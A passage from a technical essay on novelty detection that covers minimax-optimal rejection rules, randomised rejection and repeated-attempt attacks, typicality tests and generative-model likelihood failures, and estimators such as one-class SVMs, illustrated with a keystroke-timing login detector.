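| 0.30 | 0 | 0.063 | inputs outside ±1.02, with probability 0.16 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.050 | every input, with probability 0.05 |

At M = 0.25, low-density rejection does worse than rejecting inputs at random at the same false-alarm rate, because the adversary can fit 98% of its inputs into the accepted interval. The best soft rule accepts every input in a shorter interval, where the adversary can fit only 74% of its inputs, and rejects 36% of the remaining 26%.

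To see that 0.094 is the most any rule can guarantee, suppose that the adversary chooses

q(x) = min(M, c · p(x)),

with c set so that the density integrates to 1. Here c is about 1.87. The likelihood ratio never exceeds c, so a false-alarm budget of 0.05 can catch at most 0.05 · 1.87 = 0.094 of this Q.

As M rises, the interval that the rule always accepts shrinks, and the refusal probability outside it falls. Once M reaches 0.399, the peak of the normal density, the adversary can choose P itself. No rule can then guarantee more than δ, and the best soft rule is the coin rule. Low-density rejection and the coin rule are the two ends of one family of rules, and the cap determines which member is best.

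### The same result in robust statistics

Statisticians call the adversary's best choice a least favourable distribution. In 1965 Huber found such distributions for tests in which a few observations might be grossly corrupted. Huber and Strassen showed in 1973 that one can find them by minimising a family of divergences at once, which makes the two hypotheses as similar as the restrictions allow. The density min(M, c · p), which is the training density scaled up and cut off at the cap M, fits that description.

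Kassam's band model of 1981 is more general, requiring each unknown density to lie between lower and upper bounds that may vary with x. In *Old Bands, New Tracks*, Fauß and Zoubir (2015) derive a shorter formula for its least favourable distributions. If P is known exactly and q lies between 0 and M, the formula gives the least favourable q as min(M, c · p). They also prove that the same distribution is least favourable at every threshold of the likelihood-ratio test, so an adversary under a density cap doesn't need to know δ.

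The density-cap result is therefore a special case of published but little-known work. Kassam's theorem has four cases and needs up to six constants, and Fauß and Zoubir suggest that this helped discourage researchers. The review *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) reports that many signal-processing practitioners no longer seem to know of the band model.

Randomness matters more under some other restrictions. In the robust-testing problems that Gül (2026) reviews in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, each true distribution must lie close to an assumed one. If Kullback–Leibler divergence measures closeness, there may be no minimax rule among the hard rules even though there is one among the soft rules. (El-Yaniv and Nisenson use the divergence the other way round, to keep Q away from P.)

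### Can the adversary hit the gaps?

The table seems to conflict with the earlier example of stripes. At M = 0.25, a hard rule could accept everything within ±1.48 and reject thin stripes that make up 36% of the line outside that range. If q has a single peak, this rule works almost as well as randomising, and with cells of length 0.01 it is at most about 0.1 percentage points worse.

But the cap alone permits a density that is 0.25 in the gaps between the stripes and zero on the stripes. The hard rule catches no inputs from that density. The soft rule's advantage therefore depends on an adversary who can place inputs in gaps only 0.0064 of the user's standard deviation wide.

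A thief typing on a keyboard can't aim precisely at the gaps between stripes. Every possible q is therefore smooth, and sufficiently thin stripes make a hard rule nearly as good as any soft one. Software that sends invented timings straight to the login server can hit the gaps if it knows where they are. In both cases the best hard rule may differ from low-density rejection, which rejects one solid region on each side.

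### Repeated attempts

The guarantees so far concern a single input. Suppose a soft rule refuses an input with probability 0.569 and makes a fresh random choice each time. A thief who submits the same input five times gets in at least once with probability 1 − 0.569⁵, or about 94%. A hard rule that refuses the input once refuses it every time.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) studies this attack on randomised classifiers and calls its effect the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker can resubmit the same input and needs to know only the model's decisions. The attack suits systems where queries are easy to make, a failed attempt carries little risk and one success is valuable.

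A hard rule protects against repeated attempts only when they reuse the same input. At M = 0.1, low-density rejection catches 60.8% of the worst Q, but a thief who draws five independent inputs from that Q still gets in at least once about 92% of the time. An operator therefore needs a limit on failed attempts with either kind of rule. With a soft rule, the limit must also count exact repeats of refused inputs.

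Experiments on image classifiers show that randomness helps and that repetition reduces the benefit. In these experiments, an attacker makes small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters* that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one in their version of this game. On the CIFAR-10 image set, their randomised classifier kept an accuracy of 0.55 under a strong attack adapted to the defence, compared with 0.42 for a standard method of training against attacks.

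*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tests attackers who query each image five or ten times and average the answers to cancel out the randomness. Averaging weakened the randomised defences, even when the total number of queries stayed the same. The study's own defence, which adds noise to features inside the network, still did better than the others, though it somewhat lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

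These results don't carry over directly to novelty detection, because the classifiers' classes are all known in advance and the attackers start from a real image and may change it only slightly. But averaging would work at least as well against a soft novelty detector, since enough repeated queries reveal r(x) for any input the attacker chooses.

### Fixing the random choice for each input

The operator can prevent anyone from gaining by resubmitting exactly the same input by making the random choice once per input. The system can generate the random number from the input and a secret seed, so that the same input always gets the same answer. *ADS-C* (2026) uses a fixed seed in this way in its proposed defence against copying a classifier through its answers. The drawback, according to the paper, is that the errors persist, because the defence always sacrifices the same inputs.

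For a novelty detector, the size of that drawback depends on P. In the five-event example, the coin rule refuses each event with probability 1/8. If the system makes those choices once and keeps them, it has a one-in-eight chance of permanently refusing event 5, which makes up half of the user's logins. The false-alarm rate still averages 1/8 over possible seeds, but the system uses only one seed. If inputs are continuous and the choices vary over many tiny cells, the false-alarm rate will usually be close to δ for any seed.

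An attacker can get around a fixed choice by changing the input. If the system generates the random number from the exact timings, adding a hundredth of a millisecond to one key hold produces a new choice. Rounding the timings first makes this harder, but the attacker can still try values in different cells. With a refusal probability of 0.569 in each cell, five cells again give a 94% chance that at least one is accepted. An accepted input then works every time, whereas with fresh randomness it would still fail more often than not.

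A detector with a fixed seed is a hard rule. If the adversary chooses Q without knowing the seed, the detector's rejection rate, averaged over possible seeds, equals that of the soft rule. If the adversary learns the seed or maps out enough accepted inputs, the guarantee falls to that of the hard rule. For the coin rule, that guarantee is zero if the seed leaves any region accepted.

Another way to remove randomness is to take a majority vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) does this for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. It draws several sets of noise in advance, reuses them for every input and outputs the most common label. That makes sense if most of the noisy predictions are right. But a soft rejection rule relies on its rejection probabilities to control the false-alarm rate, and voting pushes those probabilities towards 0 or 1. With enough independent votes,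 an input that had a 0.569 probability of rejection is almost always rejected, and the coin rule with δ = 0.05 accepts almost every input.

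## Novel inputs that fall in dense regions

A thief who matches the user's average on every timing produces an input where the density is highest, so low-density rejection will accept it at any allowed false-alarm rate. If there is only one timing, no rule could do much better, because the user is often close to the average too. But the user is almost never close to the average on a hundred timings at once, so another rule could easily catch this thief when there are that many.

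### A hundred timings

Let P be the standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, as if the login system recorded 100 independent timings, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The density of an input depends only on its squared norm, the sum of its squared coordinates, and is highest at the origin and falls as the squared norm grows. But each coordinate adds 1 to the squared norm on average, so legitimate inputs have squared norms near 100, with a standard deviation of about 14.

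At δ = 0.05, low-density rejection accepts every input with a squared norm up to 124.3, including the origin, where the density is e^50 (about 5 × 10^21) times as high as at a squared norm of 100.

Now suppose a thief's program reproduces the user's average timings with a little noise, so that Q is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25 in every coordinate. In 100 dimensions, the thief's inputs have squared norms near 25, and low-density rejection accepts practically all of them. A rule that rejects small squared norms catches practically all of them, whereas in one dimension even the best rule against the same Q catches only 10%.

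Low-density rejection does not use this opportunity because the dense core has almost no volume. In 100 dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the 50th power of its squared radius. The ball of inputs with squared norms below 74.2 therefore takes up only about six trillionths of the accepted region, and a uniform Q would put almost no probability in that ball.

This Q also falls far outside the conditions under which low-density rejection is the best rule. At the origin it is 2^100 times as dense as P, so it violates any useful density cap. A set that contains only this Q also lacks the continuous form of Property A.

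### The typical set

An alternative is to accept inputs whose density is close to the usual value for legitimate inputs. The average of −log p(x) over P is the entropy of P, written H. For a single input, the typical set consists of all x with

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where ε sets the tolerance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, start from the general definition, which applies to a sequence of N independent inputs and averages −log p over them. As N grows, the probability that a sequence from P is typical approaches 1. One input with many independent coordinates behaves much like a long sequence.

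For the standard normal in d dimensions, the condition becomes

½ · |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε,

so the typical set is a shell around the sphere of radius √d. A detector can use the same idea by refusing 2.5% of legitimate inputs at each end. In the example, this two-sided test accepts squared norms from 74.2 to 129.6. (The interval centred exactly on 100 that holds 95% of P is nearly the same, from 72.4 to 127.6.)

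The table compares three rules with a false-alarm rate of 5% on normal query distributions with mean 0.

| Variance of Q | Refuse above 124.3 (low-density rejection) | Refuse below 74.2 or above 129.6 | Refuse below 77.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% caught | 100% caught | 100% caught |
| 0.8 | 0.03% | 32% | 45% |
| 1 (same as P) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 38% | 28% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 83% | under 0.01% |

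The two-sided test helps detect queries that vary too little, but it misses more of those that vary too much. The increase in misses is larger when Q is uniform over a very large region. Moving the outer limit from 124.3 to 129.6 makes the accepted region almost eight times as large, so the test misses almost eight times as many inputs.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows which query distributions the two-sided test suits. If Q has variance s², its likelihood ratio is proportional to

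exp((1 − 1/s²) · ‖x‖²/2).

The ratio rises with the squared norm if s² is above 1, so low-density rejection is the best rule, and falls if s² is below 1, so the rule in the last column is best. For a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution, the ratio is high at small and large squared norms and low in between. With suitable weights, it reaches the same threshold at squared norms of 74.2 and 129.6, and the two-sided test is then the best rule. An engineer who chooses the typical set is therefore assuming a different set of alternatives.

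The two-sided test is also close to low-density rejection applied to the squared norm instead of the full input. The density of the squared norm peaks at 98, and the shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability runs from about 73 to 128. The choice between the rules is therefore partly a choice of coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh stress that any density score depends on that choice.

Neither rule catches a thief who copies the user's distribution of squared norms but puts the whole deviation into one timing. A typical input from this thief has 99 perfectly average timings and one that is ten standard deviations off. Its density under P is typical, and every rule based only on p(x) rejects exactly 5% of this thief's inputs. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives a two-dimensional version and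 proves that whenever a score gives different inputs the same value, some distribution Q differs from P but has the same distribution of scores, so a detector using that score does no better than chance against Q.

### Photographs and house numbers

Interest in typical sets grew after experiments with image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed the density of images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. All three assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images. The first model, Glow, is a normalizing flow, a network that maps images reversibly to normally distributed numbers and gives an exact density. The second, PixelCNN, predicts an image one pixel at a time. The third,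 a variational autoencoder, compresses images into a short code, and its density has to be approximated.

The paper reports Glow's results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) gave 2.958 for unseen clothing and 1.833 for handwritten digits (MNIST). A low-density rule based on either model would do worse at detecting the novel images than rejecting images at random.

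The effect does not occur in reverse, since a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs higher densities. Similarly, a wide normal distribution is dense where a narrow one with the same mean puts its samples, but the narrow one has little density where many of the wide one's samples fall. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the term in the density calculation that records how the flow stretches or shrinks volume. This term was much higher for house numbers, while the density of the mapped images was slightly lower, as one would hope. But flows that change volume by the same factor everywhere also gave house numbers higher densities. The researchers then analysed a restricted type of flow and traced the difference in density partly to the variances of the two data sets.

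In their 2019 paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues noted that, of the images tested, the clothing model assigned the highest density to a completely black one, although it never generated a black image. They proposed a test that averages −log p over a batch of inputs and rejects the batch if this average is too far above or below the training average. They set the threshold by resampling legitimate images held out from training.

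| Model and legitimate images | Novel images | Batches of 2 refused | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In these experiments the test wrongly rejected at most 5% of legitimate batches. The good results depend on batches because averaging over ten images reveals a small shift in density, but a login system has to judge one attempt at a time. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet applied typicality successfully to single inputs from general distributions. The Gaussian shell relies on independent coordinates, and image pixels are far from independent.

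Larger batches don't always help either. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs. With Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, CIFAR images had an average density closer to the training average than new portraits did. No two-sided limit on density can separate the CIFAR images from the new portraits.

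### Typicality or model error?

In their typicality explanation, Nalisnick and colleagues compare house numbers to the core of the normal distribution, which has high density but so little volume that samples never land there. Their test concerns the model's typical set, but later researchers extended the claim to the true distribution of photographs. Zhang and colleagues dispute this extended claim, arguing that the true density of house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs is zero and that the models are wrong.

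They argue that if house numbers had positive density under P, no detector could separate the two sets perfectly, and a wrong model of P could detect novelty better than the right one. To demonstrate the second point, they treat a trained Glow model as the true distribution and fit another Glow model to 40,000 of its samples. With celebrity portraits as the novel inputs, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the imperfect copy had 0.98.

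Both consequences are real, but they are weak objections to typicality. In the 100-dimensional example, P and the narrow Q overlap everywhere, yet a detector can separate them with almost no errors. A wrong model can also outperform a correct one whenever its errors happen to move the score closer to the likelihood ratio.

Another of their objections is that the typical set is arbitrary. Among sequences of 100 independent binary digits, each equal to 1 with probability 75%, the sequence of all ones is the most probable, but it isn't typical, because a typical sequence has about 75 ones. Replacing one sequence that has 75 ones with the all-ones sequence keeps the typical set the same size but raises its total probability, since the all-ones sequence is 3^25 (about 850 billion) times as probable. The typical set therefore isn't the smallest set that holds its share of P, as Nalisnick and colleagues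 acknowledge in a footnote. Its justification has to come from the expected queries, such as all-ones sequences from a faulty sensor.

The strongest support for model error is a calculation of how small the error could be. Suppose P gives equal probability to a million legitimate images, and Q to 10,000 novel ones. A model moves 1% of the probability from the first group and spreads it evenly over the second. Every novel image now has probability 10^−6, slightly more than any legitimate image, but the average log-probability of legitimate images has fallen by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. If Q covers just 100 images, moving 0.01% is enough. Such a model would score almost perfectly on the usual measures and generate a novel image at most 1% of the time, so good samples are no evidence that its densities are right elsewhere.

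Zhang and colleagues suggest that smooth images such as house numbers may occupy a much smaller volume than textured photographs, as the calculation requires. They also explain that typicality tests work because rejecting inputs with unusually high densities corrects the mistake when a model wrongly gives novel images densities above the usual range. They concede that nobody can test the assumption that the true distributions don't overlap. If it holds, a perfect density would be zero on every novel image in any coordinates, so Le Lan and Dinh's argument would not affect these images.

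Other studies looked for the source of the error inside the models. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson reported in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) found the failure less severe in flows built from dense networks than in models with convolutions and coupling layers, which Glow uses. In the same study, a normal distribution with a full covariance matrix was highly competitive with the neural models. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) lowered the density of house numbers by mapping photographs to a distribution with several peaks instead of one.

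These results favour model error as at least part of the explanation, since the true density of an image can't depend on the type of network. But typicality and model error are compatible, because a model's density can be wrong for images of house numbers and also high in a region too small to produce samples. The distinction matters mostly for deciding whether to improve the model or change the test. Under either explanation, low-density rejection fails on these images until the model improves.

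### Density scores in 2025 and 2026

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked whether density works better on a network's internal representation of an image than on raw pixels. They took ResNet-18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained and fed the activations of the next-to-last layer to a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from its inputs. The model can map each input along a smooth path to normally distributed noise. The density at the end of the path, combined with the change in volume along it, gives the density of the original activations.

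They tested this density, and the density at the end of the path alone, on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark collection that divides novel images into near ones, which resemble the training images, and far ones. The comparison included six leading detectors that use the same classifiers. The table gives AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance.

| Legitimate images | Novel images | Full density | End-of-path density | Best of the six other detectors |
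|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

On CIFAR-10, density comes close to the best detectors and usually ranks house numbers as less dense than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the full density. On the near images for ImageNet-200, it is almost useless. To catch 95% of those novel images, the full density must reject 93% of the legitimate ones, while random rejection would reject 95%.

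Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for the 200 classes of ImageNet-200. Their comparison with simpler density estimates supports this. On CIFAR-10, a normal distribution with independent coordinates scored only 0.69 on near images and 0.75 on far ones, well below the diffusion model. On ImageNet-200, the same simple model scored 0.71 and 0.77, above both diffusion densities. A good density estimate should not score so far below such a crude one, unless the crude estimate's errors happen to help on the test images. The study is therefore better evidence about estimation on ImageNet-200 than about low-density rejection as a principle.

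The success on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that density works in general either. The classifier's activations are new coordinates shaped by training on labelled images, and they discard some pixel detail. Järve and colleagues justify density by the case where novel inputs are uniformly distributed. They speculate that some choice of space always makes novel inputs uniform, but finding that space would require knowing Q.

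*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) later compared detectors on four image sets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, using each in turn as the legitimate data and each of the other three as the novel data. The average AUROC over the twelve pairs was 0.584 for the density from a diffusion model, 0.701 for a typicality test, 0.838 for the strongest earlier detector and 0.897 for the paper's new detector. With CIFAR-10 as the legitimate data and SVHN as the novel data, the pair that started the debate, the AUROC was 0.545 for density, 0.714 for typicality and 0.986 for the new detector.

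The new detector combines two measurements from a diffusion model: how badly the model reconstructs an image after noise has been added, and how strongly the model's internal features respond to small changes in the image. The second was added because reconstruction error can fail in much the same way as density. Suppose that legitimate inputs lie on two parallel sheets and novel inputs lie halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet an input came from, so the model's reconstruction falls near the middle. It therefore reconstructs novel inputs almost perfectly, but legitimate ones with an error of about half the distance between the sheets.

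Javid and colleagues give an exact formula for the general case. The average reconstruction error on novel inputs minus that on legitimate inputs is the sum of two terms. One measures the mismatch between the distributions and is never negative. The other compares how hard the two kinds of input are to denoise, and it can be negative enough that novel inputs have the lower average error.

The new detector has the best average score, but it does poorly on some pairs of datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the legitimate data and celebrity portraits as the novel data, it scored only 0.544, while an older method with a lower average scored 0.887. Typicality scored 0.464, worse than chance. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also reports that typicality scores fail on celebrity portraits, because they share the underlying densities' bias towards low-complexity images. No detector in these comparisons was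 best on every pair, as one would expect from the lemma.

### Queries that someone has optimised to look familiar

The benchmarks so far use novel images that nobody chose with the detector in mind, whereas the adversary in the game knows the rule. In the 100-dimensional example, it can evade low-density rejection with inputs close to the origin. The two-sided test rejects those inputs, but the adversary can evade that test by choosing inputs with squared norms near 100. If nothing else restricts the adversary, neither rule guarantees any detection.

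Experiments approximate this game by letting an attacker alter images within a fixed limit to change the detector's decision. *RODEO* (2025) trains a detector to withstand such changes. In one test, images of a single CIFAR-10 class are legitimate and the other nine classes are novel. The AUROC, averaged over the ten choices of legitimate class, is 0.874 without an attack and 0.856 when the attacker can't see inside the model. It falls to 0.702 and 0.693 under two stronger attacks. When cats are the legitimate class, the lowest value is 0.536, close to chance.

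A detector's AUROC limits how low its miss rate can be. Because the catch rate can't fall as the false-alarm rate rises, a detector with an AUROC of A catches at most A/0.95 of novel inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. The average AUROCs above therefore imply a miss rate of at least 8% without an attack and at least 27% under the strongest one, with false alarms measured under the same conditions. For cats, the minimum is 44%. The true miss rates are probably higher, because the limit is reached only if the catch rate stops rising once the false-alarm rate passes 5%.

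Training a classifier to withstand attacks doesn't necessarily protect its novelty detector. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example in which two regions of legitimate inputs and two of outliers are far enough apart that a perfect defence exists. The results suggest that protecting the detector requires training on attacked versions of both the legitimate inputs and the outliers. The learner in the original problem can't do this because it has no sample of outliers.

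*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports averages over six conditions, five with different attacks and one with none. This is broader than testing a single attack, but an adversary would choose the attack that works best, so the worst of the six results is closer to the guarantee than their average.

Even the worst result in a study is only an upper limit on what a detector can guarantee. If an attack gets 30% of novel inputs past a detector, the detector can't guarantee to catch more than 70% against an adversary who can use that attack. A better attack may exist even if every attack in the study fails. The guarantee also depends on how far an attacker may alter an image, because that limit defines the adversary's set. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) therefore tests detectors over a range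 of limits, with attackers who know the whole model.

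## Estimating the accepted region from a sample

In practice, P is unknown, so a login system must use n recordings of the user to decide which inputs to accept. A region computed from a finite sample will rarely be exactly the minimum-volume set, but a good method gets closer to it as n grows. Researchers have proved this convergence for some popular methods but not others, under assumptions that vary by method.

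Scott and Nowak measure the error of an accepted set G as

(volume(G) − smallest possible volume) + (1 − δ − P(G)),

where a negative term counts as zero. For the standard normal at δ = 0.05, the interval [−2.1, 2.1] holds enough of P but is 0.28 too long, so its error is 0.28. The interval [−1.9, 1.9] is short enough but holds only 94.3% of P, so its error is 0.007. A method is consistent if this error goes to zero as n grows.

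Many papers instead measure the volume of the region where the estimated and true sets disagree. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel object in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005) that nobody knows how to estimate that volume from data with guaranteed accuracy, so an engineer can't use it to choose between detectors.

### Thresholding a density estimate

The most direct method, called plug-in estimation, estimates p and rejects inputs where the estimate is low. The usual estimate is an average of normal curves, one centered on each training example. The width of the curves, called the bandwidth, has to shrink as n grows, but slowly enough that each curve still overlaps many others.

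Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, prove that if the integrated squared error of a density estimate goes to zero, then the excess mass of its level set at a fixed threshold t, below the peak of p, converges to that of the true level set. However, plug-in estimation solves a harder problem than necessary. A detector only has to determine whether the density is above or below the threshold, but Scott and Nowak note that convergence results for plug-in methods typically assume that p is smooth everywhere.

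Nearest-neighbour methods use distances instead of estimating the density. If the K-th nearest training example to x is at distance R, a ball of radius R around x holds about K/n of the probability mass of P, so a small R means a high density. Root and colleagues use these distances to estimate the p-value defined earlier. Their score for x is the share of training examples whose distance to their own K-th nearest neighbour is at least R.

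Suppose K = 1 and the training examples are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, whose nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4. A new input at 1.5 is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour and scores 1. An input at 5 is 2 from its nearest neighbours and scores 0.2, because only one of the five training examples, the one at 7, is at least that far from its own. An input at 12 is 5 from its nearest neighbour, farther than any training example is, and scores 0. The detector rejects inputs that score below δ.

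Root and colleagues prove that the score converges to the true p-value if K grows suitably with n and the density has bounded first and second derivatives. The proof splits the sample in two to keep the distances independent. Scoring an input requires computing its distances to the training examples, so they also train a faster model to reproduce the ranking and show that this model converges too.

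The local outlier factor, introduced in 2000, is based on neighbours but does not estimate a density level set. It compares an input's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe it as a heuristic. Inputs deep inside any cluster score about 1, so the method treats the middle of a sparse cluster as being as normal as the middle of a dense one. Low-density rejection would reject the sparse cluster first.

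### The smallest set that holds enough of the sample

Scott and Nowak estimate the set directly. They fix a class of candidate sets, such as all balls or all unions of cells in a grid. They also fix a tolerance ε large enough that, with probability at least 1 − η, every candidate's share of the sample is within ε of its true probability. They then choose the smallest candidate that holds at least 1 − δ − ε of the sample.

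To prove the guarantee, suppose that all the sample shares are within ε of the true probabilities. The chosen set holds at least 1 − δ − ε of the sample, so it holds at least 1 − δ − 2ε of P. The smallest candidate that holds at least 1 − δ of P also holds at least 1 − δ − ε of the sample, so it could have been chosen, and the chosen set is no larger. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − η, the chosen set is no larger than the best set in the class and falls short of the required mass by at most 2ε.

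Under the relaxed rule, all of the error is in the accepted region's probability mass, which means extra false alarms. Requiring the region to contain a larger share of the sample moves the error into its volume. In Scott and Nowak's simulations with a two-dimensional normal distribution, requiring exactly 1 − δ of the sample gave a smaller total error than the relaxed rule.

For a grid, the method is easy to carry out. The learner sorts the cells by the number of examples they contain and accepts the fullest cells first until it has enough of the sample. If the inputs lie in a unit cube with d dimensions, and the grid has k cells along each side, the tolerance is

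ε = √[(k^d · ln 2 + ln(2/η)) / 2n].

For a square divided into 15 cells along each side, ε is about 0.09 with 10,000 examples and η = 0.05. Keeping the same ε and cell width in ten dimensions would require about 2.5 × 10^13 examples.

A coarse grid can't follow the boundary of the true set, while a fine one makes ε large. If k grows with n but k^d grows more slowly than n, both errors vanish. Scott and Nowak prove that the method then converges for every P on the cube, even one with flat regions or no density. They also give a version that chooses k from the data by adding a penalty of 2ε to the volume.

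### The one-class support vector machine

The one-class support vector machine, the method of Schölkopf and colleagues that separates the data from the origin, remains one of the most popular detectors. With the usual kernel, it computes

f(x) = Σ γ_i · k(x, x_i),

where k(x, x_i) is a normal curve of width σ centred on training example i. The detector accepts x if f(x) reaches a threshold that the training also determines. The weights γ_i add up to 1, and none exceeds 1/(νn), where the operator chooses ν between 0 and 1. Only examples on or outside the boundary get positive weights, so a new input has to be compared with those examples alone.

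As Thomas and colleagues explain, at most a share ν of the training examples lies outside the accepted region. If P has a density, both this share and the false-alarm rate converge to ν as n grows. Setting ν = δ therefore makes the false-alarm rate converge to δ, but the accepted region is not necessarily a minimum-volume set.

But many regions have the right false-alarm rate, and ν doesn't determine which one the machine finds. Suppose that σ is much larger than the spread of the data. Each normal curve is then nearly a parabola over the range that matters, and

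f(x) ≈ constant − (x − c)²/(2σ²),

where c is the weighted average of the examples. The accepted region is an interval centred at c. For the earlier distribution with peaks at −4 and 4, the machine with ν = 0.05 would accept roughly [−5.645, 5.645] if it had enough data. The false-alarm rate would be correct, but the interval is 44% longer than the minimum-volume set. An input of 0, in the middle of the gap between the peaks, even gets the highest score of all.

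Shrinking σ fixes this in the limit. Vert and Vert analyse an equivalent form of the machine, which minimises

average of max(0, 1 − f(x_i)) + λ · ‖f‖².

They hold λ fixed while σ goes to zero slowly enough. The norm ‖f‖² then approaches the integral of f², so in the limit the machine can choose the value a = f(x) separately at every point, by minimising

p(x) · max(0, 1 − a) + λa².

The minimum is at a = p(x)/(2λ) if that is at most 1, and at a = 1 otherwise. Vert and Vert prove that f converges to this truncated density, for bounded densities on a bounded region with a mild continuity condition. Thresholding f at t/(2λ) therefore gives a consistent estimate of the level set L(t) for every t below 2λ. Where the density exceeds 2λ, the limiting function is flat, so it can't be used to distinguish dense inputs from very dense ones.

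The machine's own threshold in this form is f = 1, where the flat part begins, so a small error in f there can move the boundary a long way. It is safer to choose a larger ν, which corresponds to a larger λ, and then lower the threshold. For a standard normal distribution with its far tails cut off, setting 2λ = 0.103 makes f follow the density outside ±1.645. Accepting inputs with f(x) ≥ 0.57 then gives [−1.96, 1.96], the right set for δ = 0.05.

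Thomas and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with samples from a mixture of normal distributions. When they set ν so that the machine accepted at least 95% of the examples, no bandwidth gave a good approximation of the minimum-volume set. With ν = 0.4 and 1,000 examples, the accepted region was too small, but f had the right shape in the tails. They therefore train with a large ν, reset the threshold on examples held out from training, and combine the results from several random splits.

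### Turning the problem into classification

An ordinary two-class learner can also find the level set if, as in the uniform case described earlier, the engineer trains it to separate legitimate examples from artificial ones. Suppose that the artificial inputs come from a reference measure that is a probability distribution, that p is the density of P relative to it, and that legitimate inputs make up a share s of the combined data. The probability that an input x is legitimate is then

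s · p(x) / (s · p(x) + 1 − s).

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when p(x) > (1 − s)/s. Steinwart and colleagues therefore set s = 1/(1 + t), so that the best classifier accepts the level set at threshold t. For the standard normal with artificial inputs uniform on [−10, 10], the threshold for δ = 0.05 is 0.058 · 20 ≈ 1.17 relative to the uniform distribution, which gives s ≈ 0.46.

Engineers had long trained detectors on artificial outliers as a heuristic. The formula shows what such a detector learns and how the mix of real and artificial inputs determines the threshold. It also leads to a measure of performance, since

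excess mass of the accepted set = 1 − (1 + t) · classification error.

The engineer can estimate the classification error from held-out legitimate inputs and the reference measure, without any real novelties. Steinwart and colleagues prove that the error approaches its minimum exactly when the estimated set approaches the level set, as long as the region where p equals t has no volume.

The excess classification error bounds the volume of disagreement more tightly when p crosses the threshold t more steeply. If the region where p is within a small distance u of t has a volume of at most a constant times u^q, the volume of disagreement is at most a constant times the excess error raised to the power q/(1 + q). The standard normal density crosses its threshold with a nonzero slope, so q = 1 and the volume of disagreement is at most proportional to the square root of the excess error. A density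 that is flatter near t has a smaller q, which gives a weaker bound.

*Density Level Detection is Classification* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2004) proves consistency and learning rates for a support vector machine built this way. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) compares one-class and two-class machines and finds the two-class methods more reliable. According to El-Yaniv and Nisenson, the two-class machine found significantly smaller sets at about the same false-alarm rate.

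### El-Yaniv and Nisenson's algorithm

Steinwart and colleagues' method needs the threshold t, but an operator usually knows only δ. It also needs artificial inputs from a distribution that covers P, which is wasteful if most of the space is empty and impossible if uniform inputs would have to cover an unbounded space. El-Yaniv and Nisenson's algorithm avoids both problems:

1. Divide the input space into a grid of cells with side g. They suggest g = n^(−1/(d+2)), so that cells shrink as n grows but the average number of examples in a cell still rises.
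2. Keep the occupied cells, which are those that contain at least one training example.
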